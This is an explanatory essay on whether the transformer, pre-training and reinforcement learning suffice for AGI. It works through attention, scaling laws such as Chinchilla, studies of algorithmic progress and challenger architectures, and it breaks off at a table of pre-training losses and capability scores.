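# Do the fundamental concepts needed for AGI already exist?

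## What the claim says and what would count as a new concept

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a capable person. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hope to reach it with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their models rest on three main ideas. The transformer is a 2017 neural network design in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which became widely known in 2024, trains the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Some researchers believe that AGI requires only these ideas, more computing power and some refinement. Others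 expect that at least one more idea of similar importance is missing.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into numbers, which pass through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result, and the network outputs a prediction at the end. The weights hold what the network has learned. Training sets them by gradient descent. The computer starts with random weights, measures the error L on some examples, works out which direction of change in each weight w would lower the error, and moves the weight a little that way. The new w is the old w minus η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The computer repeats the measurement and adjustment an enormous number of times.

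In pre-training, the error comes from next-token prediction. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives an error of 10 bits. The average error on text the model has not seen is its log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, and lower is better. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that actually comes next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pre-training creates.

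In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt and receives a score, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. This doesn't require a text to copy. The score can come from a person, the result of a game, or a program that checks a sum.

### Old methods, new data

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Jack Morris, states the claim most bluntly. Morris counts four breakthroughs behind today's language models. The first was deep neural networks, which have many layers and took off in 2012 when one named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. The second was the transformer, which Google researchers proposed in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* and which led within about a year to the first GPT and Google's BERT. The third was learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training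 steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The fourth was reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

According to Morris, none of this needed a new principle. Deep networks and transformers learn by imitating known answers, with a measure of error that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Human feedback and reasoning use reinforcement learning methods that date from 1992. Each breakthrough instead made it possible to learn from a kind of data that nobody had used at scale before. AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and transformers used the text of the web. Human feedback added people's judgements of good writing, and reasoning added verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's output.

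Morris also suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer, the field might have trained some other design on the same web text and got much the same result. The evidence is a single case. Researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a rival to the transformer, in hundreds of ways, and it ended up roughly level with a transformer trained on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. An older essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, argued similarly that putting datasets first might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

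One matched pair is weak evidence for such a general ceiling, and the team that produced it already knew what performance to aim for. Morris also credits data with progress that partly depended on ideas. Compilers existed for decades before o1, and the web was full of text well before 2017, but this data went unused until somebody had a method and enough computing power to learn from it. Morris predicts that a fifth breakthrough, perhaps from video or robots, will revive something old, but doesn't quite say that the field already has what it needs. Someone could accept this view of where breakthroughs come from and still think that AGI is several breakthroughs away.

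The ingredients also look older or newer depending on which date one picks for each. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a brain-inspired program that adjusted the strength of its own connections, in the late 1950s, more than fifty years before AlexNet, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. Ronald Williams published the policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning in 1992. Morris tentatively traces human feedback to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, but Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained agents from human comparisons in 2017. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, the practice now known as chain of thought.

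| Ingredient | Idea published | Made to work at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that adjusts its own weights | Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | AlexNet, 2012 |
| Pre-training by next-token prediction | Shannon, 1948 (predicting text); GPT, 2018 (pre-training a transformer) | GPT-2, 2019; GPT-3, 2020 |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Williams, 1992 | AlphaGo, 2016 (board games); o1, 2024 (reasoning in language models) |
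| Transformer | *Attention Is All You Need*, 2017 | GPT and BERT, 2018 |
| Learning from human feedback | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
| Chain of thought | Wei and colleagues, 2022 | o1, 2024 |

The step from GPT to GPT-2 gives some idea of what happened between the two dates. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, described it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei*. The first GPT learned from roughly a billion words, mostly fiction, and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. That fits Morris's account well, although GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger.

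The recent lags are much shorter than the old ones, perhaps because the field has become quicker at putting ideas to use. But the pattern may mean less than it seems to, because a list of successes can't include an idea from 2017 that will take until 2040 to work. The next basic idea could also be working inside a company now, without outsiders knowing. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that convinced OpenAI it could scale the training of reasoning models came in mid-2023, more than a year before the public saw o1.

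This makes "already exist" ambiguous. If it means that somebody has published an early version of each idea, the claim is almost certainly true but uninformative, since the literature contains early versions of nearly every idea. The version worth arguing about is that the ideas already shown to work at scale are enough for AGI.

### Three versions, and what would refute them

In its strict form, the claim is that adding computing power, data and training time to the known concepts is enough to produce AGI. Amodei comes close to this. In 2017 he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Patel that he still holds it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of points about numerical stability. OpenAI's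 president, Greg Brockman, was just as direct in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI".

The strict claim fails if bigger runs of the same recipe stop improving models somewhere below human level. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest checking whether models get better at truly unfamiliar tasks, questions of cause and effect, and long problems with many steps once training runs cost $10 billion or more. A falling loss would not settle the question, because both camps expect further gains on the usual measures. No laboratory holds its methods fixed while it scales, so nobody tests the effect of scale alone. Amodei's list is also loosely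 defined. "An objective that can keep scaling" covers reinforcement learning, which he regards as a continuation of the same pattern, and it would also cover the next objective that somebody invents.

On a weaker version of the claim, the known concepts suffice with refinements. A refinement keeps the existing ideas but makes them work better or use less computing power, as with better-filtered data or a more efficient way to compute attention. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many incremental improvements. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and no single improvement would have to be as big an idea as the transformer.

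To refute this version, somebody would have to reach AGI with a system that replaces one of the basic ideas or adds an equally basic one, while well-funded rivals without the new idea got stuck. The rivals' failure matters because a new design might be better without being necessary, just as jet engines improved aeroplanes but were not needed to cross the Atlantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission that AGI depends on such a discovery. But in the quoted words Altman predicts only that a better architecture can be found, which is compatible with thinking the current one could lead to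 AGI.

The weakest version of the claim is that no new idea as basic as the known ones will be needed soon enough to change forecasts, even if the known ones are not enough to reach AGI. Anyone looking a few years ahead could then extrapolate from current methods without settling whether AGI needs new concepts. A break in the trend in either direction would refute this version. Capability might flatten for several years while spending kept rising, and recover only after a new idea, or a new idea might speed up progress so much that the extrapolations underestimated it.

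Someone can think an idea is missing and still expect AGI soon. Jerry Tworek worked on o1 at OpenAI and has since left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports his view that AGI first requires continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after a model's release. He once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but he no longer does. He still expects AGI by about 2029.

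### Where refinement ends

Continual learning also best shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues describe the present recipe as pre-training, then several stages of fine-tuning, then written reasoning, retrieval and tools, with the model's weights frozen while it is in use. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for human-level AGI. They cite no survey, but if they are right, few researchers hold the strict version of the claim. The missing pieces they list include near-unlimited context (how much a model can keep in view at once), continual learning and sound decision-making in interactive settings.

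They then class all of these as "evolutions" of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, and their examples include spiking neurons, analog computing and pre-training by reinforcement learning. So the DeepMind report supports, or at least does not contradict, the claim that known concepts suffice with refinements. Tworek considers continual learning one of the last important building blocks before AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026). Someone who counts continual learning as one of those breakthroughs will say that the known concepts fall short, even while agreeing with the DeepMind report about everything current models can and cannot do.

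Genewein and colleagues apply the word "evolution" to topics on which a very large and active community already works with frontier-scale models (the most capable of their day). This criterion is odd because it depends on research activity rather than the depth of the change. Attention was a busy topic in machine translation before 2017, so the transformer might have passed for an evolution too. Their report also classifies some items awkwardly. It discusses designs such as Mamba, which do away with standard attention, among the evolutions. It puts world models, which predict how a situation will change, in both categories, with explicit ones as a possible paradigm shift and robust internal ones as part of the current paradigm's growth.

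Edward Chang's *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026) is another hard case. Chang argues that language models are necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and proposes adding a layer that checks their reasoning, remembers commitments and decides when to refuse an answer. This would leave the transformer and pre-training unchanged. Until someone shows how much the layer adds, we can't tell whether it is a refinement or an idea as basic as those two.

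Whether continual learning requires a new concept depends on how a system does it. A model might keep notes in a file and reread them, its developers might retrain it every night with familiar methods, or it might update its own weights as it works, using a new rule that does not overwrite older skills. Notes and nightly retraining are refinements, because they leave the transformer, pre-training and reinforcement learning as they are. A new paradigm replaces one of those ideas or adds something equally basic, as a new learning rule would if everything else came to depend on it. By the same reasoning, a fundamental concept is an idea without which nobody could have built today's frontier models. Morris would object that the transformer itself might fail that test, if another design could have worked in its place.

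The list of known concepts has also grown during the debate. According to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, some people felt around the release of GPT-4 in 2023 that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. Someone who said then that the transformer and pre-training were enough was wrong if reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as a new concept, and otherwise right with refinements.

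Definitions of AGI also differ in how much they require. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is lower than "a capable person" on almost all of them. Sarma and colleagues require it to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says AGI is already here, but by AGI he means an agent that can create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. On Huang's definition, the existing concepts have already been enough. A system with frozen weights and a good set of notes might be able to match the median person on a long list of separate tasks, but it would be much harder for such a system to learn a job over several years, as an employee does.

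## The transformer: replaced, or only refined since 2017?

The meaning of a word often depends on other words, sometimes distant ones. A transformer handles this with attention, an operation that adds information from other tokens to the numbers representing each token. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built a whole network around attention. Frontier models still use it, but as of 2026 some of the largest use much less of it.

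### How attention works

An attention layer receives each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the 2017 design). The layer multiplies the vector by three learned grids of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at this position, the key represents what kind of information the token contains, and the value is that information.

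To update one token, the computer compares its query with every token's key by taking their dot product: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, because very large scores make training difficult. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked in matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

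Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Take the phrase "the river bank", with invented vectors of two numbers each, and suppose that the query for "bank" is (1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| river | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.73 | (0, 4) |
| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.18 | (2, 0) |

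The output for "bank" is 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.73 × (0, 4) + 0.18 × (2, 0), or about (0.4, 3.0). Most of that comes from "river", so later layers can treat "bank" as the side of a river and not a place that keeps money.

The 2017 model ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, with separate learned weights, so that each could pick up a different kind of relation. After attention, each token's vector went through a small feed-forward network with two layers of ordinary units. A transformer that generates text also needs a mask that sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero. Otherwise it could look up the token it is supposed to predict.

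### What it fixed

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks, most commonly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and computes each new state from the previous state and the current token. A fact at the start of a 1,000-token text can therefore affect the end only if it survives about a thousand updates, and during training the error signal has to pass back through the same updates. Attention avoids this long path by connecting any two tokens in a single step.

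A recurrent network's thousand updates also have to happen in order. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, so the network leaves much of their capacity idle. During training, the whole text is already available, so a transformer can process every position at the same time, mostly through large matrix multiplications. When it generates text, it still produces one token at a time.

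Bahdanau and colleagues had already added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, as *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) recounts. Vaswani and colleagues created the transformer by removing the recurrence and keeping the attention. Their larger model, trained for three and a half days on eight processors, scored 28.4 on an English-to-German test that measures overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about the same amount of computation.

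The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. That hardly mattered for single sentences, but a million-token text has about a trillion pairs, and much of the work on the transformer since 2017 has gone into avoiding that computation.

### The design in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so the comparison has to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and usually come with a technical report. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also remarks on how similar GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek V3 (2024) are in structure.

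A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, and a small scoring network picks a few of them for each token. This lets a model have far more parameters (weights) than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. This is a refinement, since it leaves attention unchanged. The idea is also older than the transformer, and a mixture-of-experts system was among those that Vaswani and colleagues' transformer outperformed.

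Position encodings have changed more often. The attention formula does not account for word order, so the 2017 model added a pattern of sine waves to each token's vector. Many later models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no position encodings, but it can still pick up word order from the mask and from layers that process the text in sequence. These are small refinements too, since even in 2017 learned encodings worked about as well as the sine waves.

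Reducing the computation and memory that attention needs matters more for long texts. To write each new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and the cache that stores them grows with the text. DeepSeek's latest design merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Some layers then attend only to the entries that look most relevant, while others compress more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, the Pro model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor needed. DeepSeek says the series retains the transformer architecture, which seems right, since the layers still match queries to keys and add up values.

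Linear attention is harder to classify. Because of the softmax, an ordinary layer has to go back to every old key for each new query. Suppose the weight between a query q and a key k were simply φ(q)·φ(k), for some fixed function φ. Then, leaving out the step that makes the weights add up to 1, the sum can be regrouped:

Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q)ᵀ Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ

The sum on the right no longer involves q. The computer can keep it as a single matrix S, add φ(k)vᵀ when a new token arrives, and discard the old keys and values. Memory stays constant, and total computation grows only in proportion to length. But recurrent networks also update a state one token at a time, and *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention can be treated as a recurrent network. Unlike older recurrent networks, it can still train in parallel, because the updates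 are simple sums.

A matrix of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, uses the space more efficiently. It looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key, writes in only the difference between that and the new value, and lets different rows fade at different rates (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Developers also keep some full-attention layers for exact recall, usually one for every three linear layers, as in the AliceAI model and the 250-billion-parameter model of the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

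Kimi K3 is by far the largest of these hybrids, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 linear layers out of 93. In K3.1 Pro, which followed in the autumn, Moonshot replaced the other 24 layers with sparse attention, which draws on at most 2,048 earlier positions per query. So in a very long text, no layer of K3.1 Pro applies the 2017 formula to all the preceding text, and about three quarters of the layers are recurrent in the sense that Vaswani and colleagues set out to avoid.

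K3 could reasonably be described as no longer a transformer. It could also be called a refinement, because it keeps the queries, keys, values, feed-forward layers and next-token training, and the gain is mostly in efficiency. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test at a million tokens in which the earlier Kimi Linear model took 1.84 milliseconds per token, against 11.48 for a conventional design. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), says K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 because of its new structure and better data and training. That is less than a year's progress at the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and a replacement for the transformer should probably do more than keep up with the trend. Still, developers could phase out the transformer by removing the remaining attention a few layers at a time, without any single model looking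 like a new paradigm.

K3 at least shows that a mostly linear model can perform nearly as well as the best models. Vals AI, an independent tester, ranked it second overall behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026). K3.1 Pro's results are uneven. According to a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it scored 65.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%, but only 39.4% on a set of very hard exam questions, where GPT-6 Astra scored 65.8%. K3 also lagged in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of stronger models. If so, some of its ability comes from models whose architecture outsiders don't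 know.

This doesn't rule out that a closed laboratory has already replaced the transformer. The closed models' lead over K3.1 Pro could come from a better architecture, but more computing power, better data or more reinforcement learning would explain it equally well.

### How much of the progress came from the transformer

Two studies have tried to measure what better methods have contributed to pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their errors on standard sets of text. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. They added the publication year Y, so that each parameter and each token could count for more as methods improved:

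L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants the team fitted to the data, with a and b measuring the speed of progress. The computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. But growth in computing power contributed more to the improvement than better methods did. That gives some support to people like Amodei, who think scale matters more than clever techniques. However, the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

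The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this isn't true of the transformer. They first replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisation and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76, whereas the trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

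To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also built a "retro" transformer without several of the improvements made since 2017, and it improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one. The refinements they tested therefore save a roughly fixed proportion of the computation, while the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the run.

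The team then extended these lines to the computing budgets of 2023. By that estimate, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the switch accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures suggest that one new idea, the transformer, saved far more compute than all the later architectural refinements combined.

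The 352 figure is a long extrapolation, though. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the smallest budget used to fit the lines, so a small error in either slope would change the figure a lot. The LSTMs also had only one layer and lacked later improvements, and nobody has spent years learning how to scale them as people have with transformers. The finding that the gap widens with scale is better supported, because the gap already widens within the experiments.

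There may also be a selection effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs but suggests that growing computing budgets may have led researchers to look for methods that suited them. Had budgets stayed flat, researchers might have found better methods for small runs.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that future progress may depend more on finding new architectures than on refining the current one. This is one of the better arguments for expecting big gains from another basic idea. But it concerns the compute needed to reach a given error in pre-training, and a route to AGI that uses less compute need not be the only one. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which have improved a great deal without a new architecture.

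Small improvements can add up too. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a 124-million-parameter model to a given error as quickly as possible on a fixed set of chips. The first dozen records cut the time from 45 minutes to about five, and by January 2025 it was under three. Contestants changed the position encodings, the activation functions, the software for computing attention and much else, but the record-setting models remained transformers. Later records generally saved less time than early ones.

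Gundlach and colleagues found less than a tenfold gain at small scale. The speedrun's fifteenfold gain can be larger because the speedrun measures time, which also falls when the chips are used more fully, and because contestants tuned everything to a single target. Some of the gains have carried over to much larger models. DeepSeek-V4 was trained partly with Muon, a rule for adjusting the weights that became known through the speedrun, and Kimi K3 uses a variant of it.

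### A jump or a continuation?

These results bear on an old dispute. Some people see the transformer as a jump that nobody could have predicted from the trend in recurrent networks. Others see it as the next step in a fairly steady trend. They can point out that attention arrived three years earlier and that the best published results improved only somewhat faster after 2017 than before.

Ho and colleagues tested statistical models in which the benefit of scale could vary with the architecture or over time. These fitted about as well as their main model, which assumes smooth progress, so the historical record can't settle whether the transformer brought a jump or continued a smooth trend. Controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues favour a jump, because the transformer improved faster with scale than an LSTM did.

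Both sides could be right, one about design and the other about performance. If the transformer's advantage was modest at first and grew with budgets, performance would have improved fairly smoothly despite the sharp break in design. Researchers also tend to adopt a new design only once it is at least slightly better than the old one, which makes the break even harder to see. The next basic idea might look equally unremarkable at first.

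The same experiments test Morris's suggestion that some other design, trained on the same web text, would have done about as well as the transformer. For LSTMs, this looks wrong in practice. An LSTM might eventually reach the same error with enough computing power, but it would need 352 times as many operations. Even that figure understates the problem, because it ignores how badly recurrent networks use parallel chips.

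Newer designs support the suggestion better. The technical report on *Kimi Linear*, the 48-billion-parameter forerunner of K3, says that its hybrid is the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. If several modern designs can learn equally well from the same text, the exact form of attention matters less than having some efficient way to connect distant tokens. But these designs came after the transformer and use its queries, keys and values, so they are poor evidence that the field would have done as well if nobody had invented it.

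### Challengers

State-space models are the best-known alternative. Like linear attention, they keep a state of fixed size and update it with a simple rule that computers can run in parallel during training. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the most influential one, Mamba, in 2023. They tested it at up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported that it matched transformers about twice its size. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia compared 8-billion-parameter models and found that pure Mamba models fell behind transformers on tasks that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on average. Since then, developers have mostly built hybrids, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-H, one of several cited in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026).

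In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), the company Pathway proposed a more radical change, a network loosely modelled on the brain in which connections between artificial neurons strengthen as the model reads. Pathway reported that it performed as well as a transformer, but compared it with GPT-2-style models of at most about a billion parameters. The network also uses a form of linear attention, so it is closer to the hybrids than the brain comparison suggests.

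Its successor attracted more attention. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 that the researchers saw it as the start of a "post-transformer" era, and that it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The model stores the examples in a recurrent memory, then repeatedly updates an internal state until it has an answer. It saves a lot of computation by not writing out a chain of thought.

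With only 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting solved 34.2% but cost about 57 times as much, or 11 times as much after OpenAI cut its prices. Pathway's figure is the cost of its own hardware time, while OpenAI's is the price it charges customers.

More importantly, Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, whereas GPT 5.6 Luna is a general language model that can also write an essay or fix a program, so BDH-CQ ought to be cheaper. BDH-CQ had limits even within its speciality. After examples with two to four coloured bars, it could sort five bars by height almost perfectly, but it got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. Auditors reproduced the headline score, but they were co-authors of the paper and had no access to the weights. Pathway has also kept the exact update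 rules and training recipe secret. The result is interesting evidence that a model can reason without writing its steps down. It provides almost no evidence about whether the design could replace the transformer in a language model, because nobody has reported testing BDH-CQ as one.

Kimi K3 has almost 19,000 times as many parameters as BDH-CQ. If an architecture's advantage can grow with scale, as the transformer's seems to have done, then a design that wins at 150 million parameters might lose its lead at a trillion, and one that looks mediocre might pull ahead. Finding out takes an expensive training run, and among the published alternatives to a standard transformer, only the hybrids have had one near the frontier.

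## Pre-training at scale: from GPT-3 to the loss records of 2026

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had almost the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Its error continued the downward trend seen in smaller models, although many people had expected so large an increase to bring diminishing or even negative returns. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any training on that task or any change to its weights.

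In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern treated this as support for the old and unpopular theory that simple neural networks and learning methods become intelligent once they have enough varied experience and computing power. This theory is close to the one in Amodei's 2017 memo and to the strict version of the claim that the known concepts are enough.

Gwern also offered a conjecture about why predicting text might lead to such skills. A network can start to predict sums by memorising common ones, like 2 + 2 = 4. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, so past some point the simplest set of weights that predicts them all is one that can add. The ability to learn from examples could arise in a similar way, because web text contains countless slightly different tasks, and a general method for picking up tasks takes less room than a separate solution to each.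 Although GPT-3's error on unseen text was predictable, the abilities that came with it were not. Gwern noted that nothing in the model's scores on standard tests would have led anyone to expect such varied writing.

### The Chinchilla law

A few months before GPT-3's release, Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues published the trend it followed. They found that loss falls as a power law of computing power, so each tenfold increase lowers it by about the same proportion. They advised putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs, which made large models with little training look better than they were. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

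Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised this advice after training more than 400 transformers, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then built a model called Chinchilla on that principle, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. They also fitted a formula to the losses of all their models:

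L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the kind of text and the training method.

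The original constants were unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and found it inconsistent with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used to find the best model size. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a collection of web text and got A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488, E ≈ 1.87 and α = β ≈ 0.3527. These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits.

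For Chinchilla, these constants give

L = 1.869 + 521/(70 × 10⁹)^0.3527 + 1,488/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3527 = 1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077 = 2.024

The table shows the same calculation for a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size and for two larger models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times the computation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row |
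|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.219 | |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.024 | 0.195 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.938 | 0.086 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.900 | 0.038 |

Each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less than half as much. Making Chinchilla ten times larger but training it on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.043, because the part of the loss due to limited data would not change.

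The formula also gives the best balance between model size and data. When α equals β, the loss for a fixed amount of computation is lowest when the two penalties are equal. This requires D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), or about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and its penalties were 0.056 for size and 0.133 for data, so more text would have lowered its loss much more than more parameters would have.

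### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

This arithmetic worried people by late 2024. A model ten times larger needed ten times as much text, and the supply of good text on the web was limited. Developers could train on the same text several times or generate new text with existing models, but nobody outside the companies knew how much that would help. The models on sale also seemed to have stopped growing. Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that there was growing evidence that pre-training "may be hitting a wall" and that the major companies were turning to reasoning instead.

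GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. It was then OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, but it was expensive, and many users found it only slightly better than much cheaper models. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show why it disappointed. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

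| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

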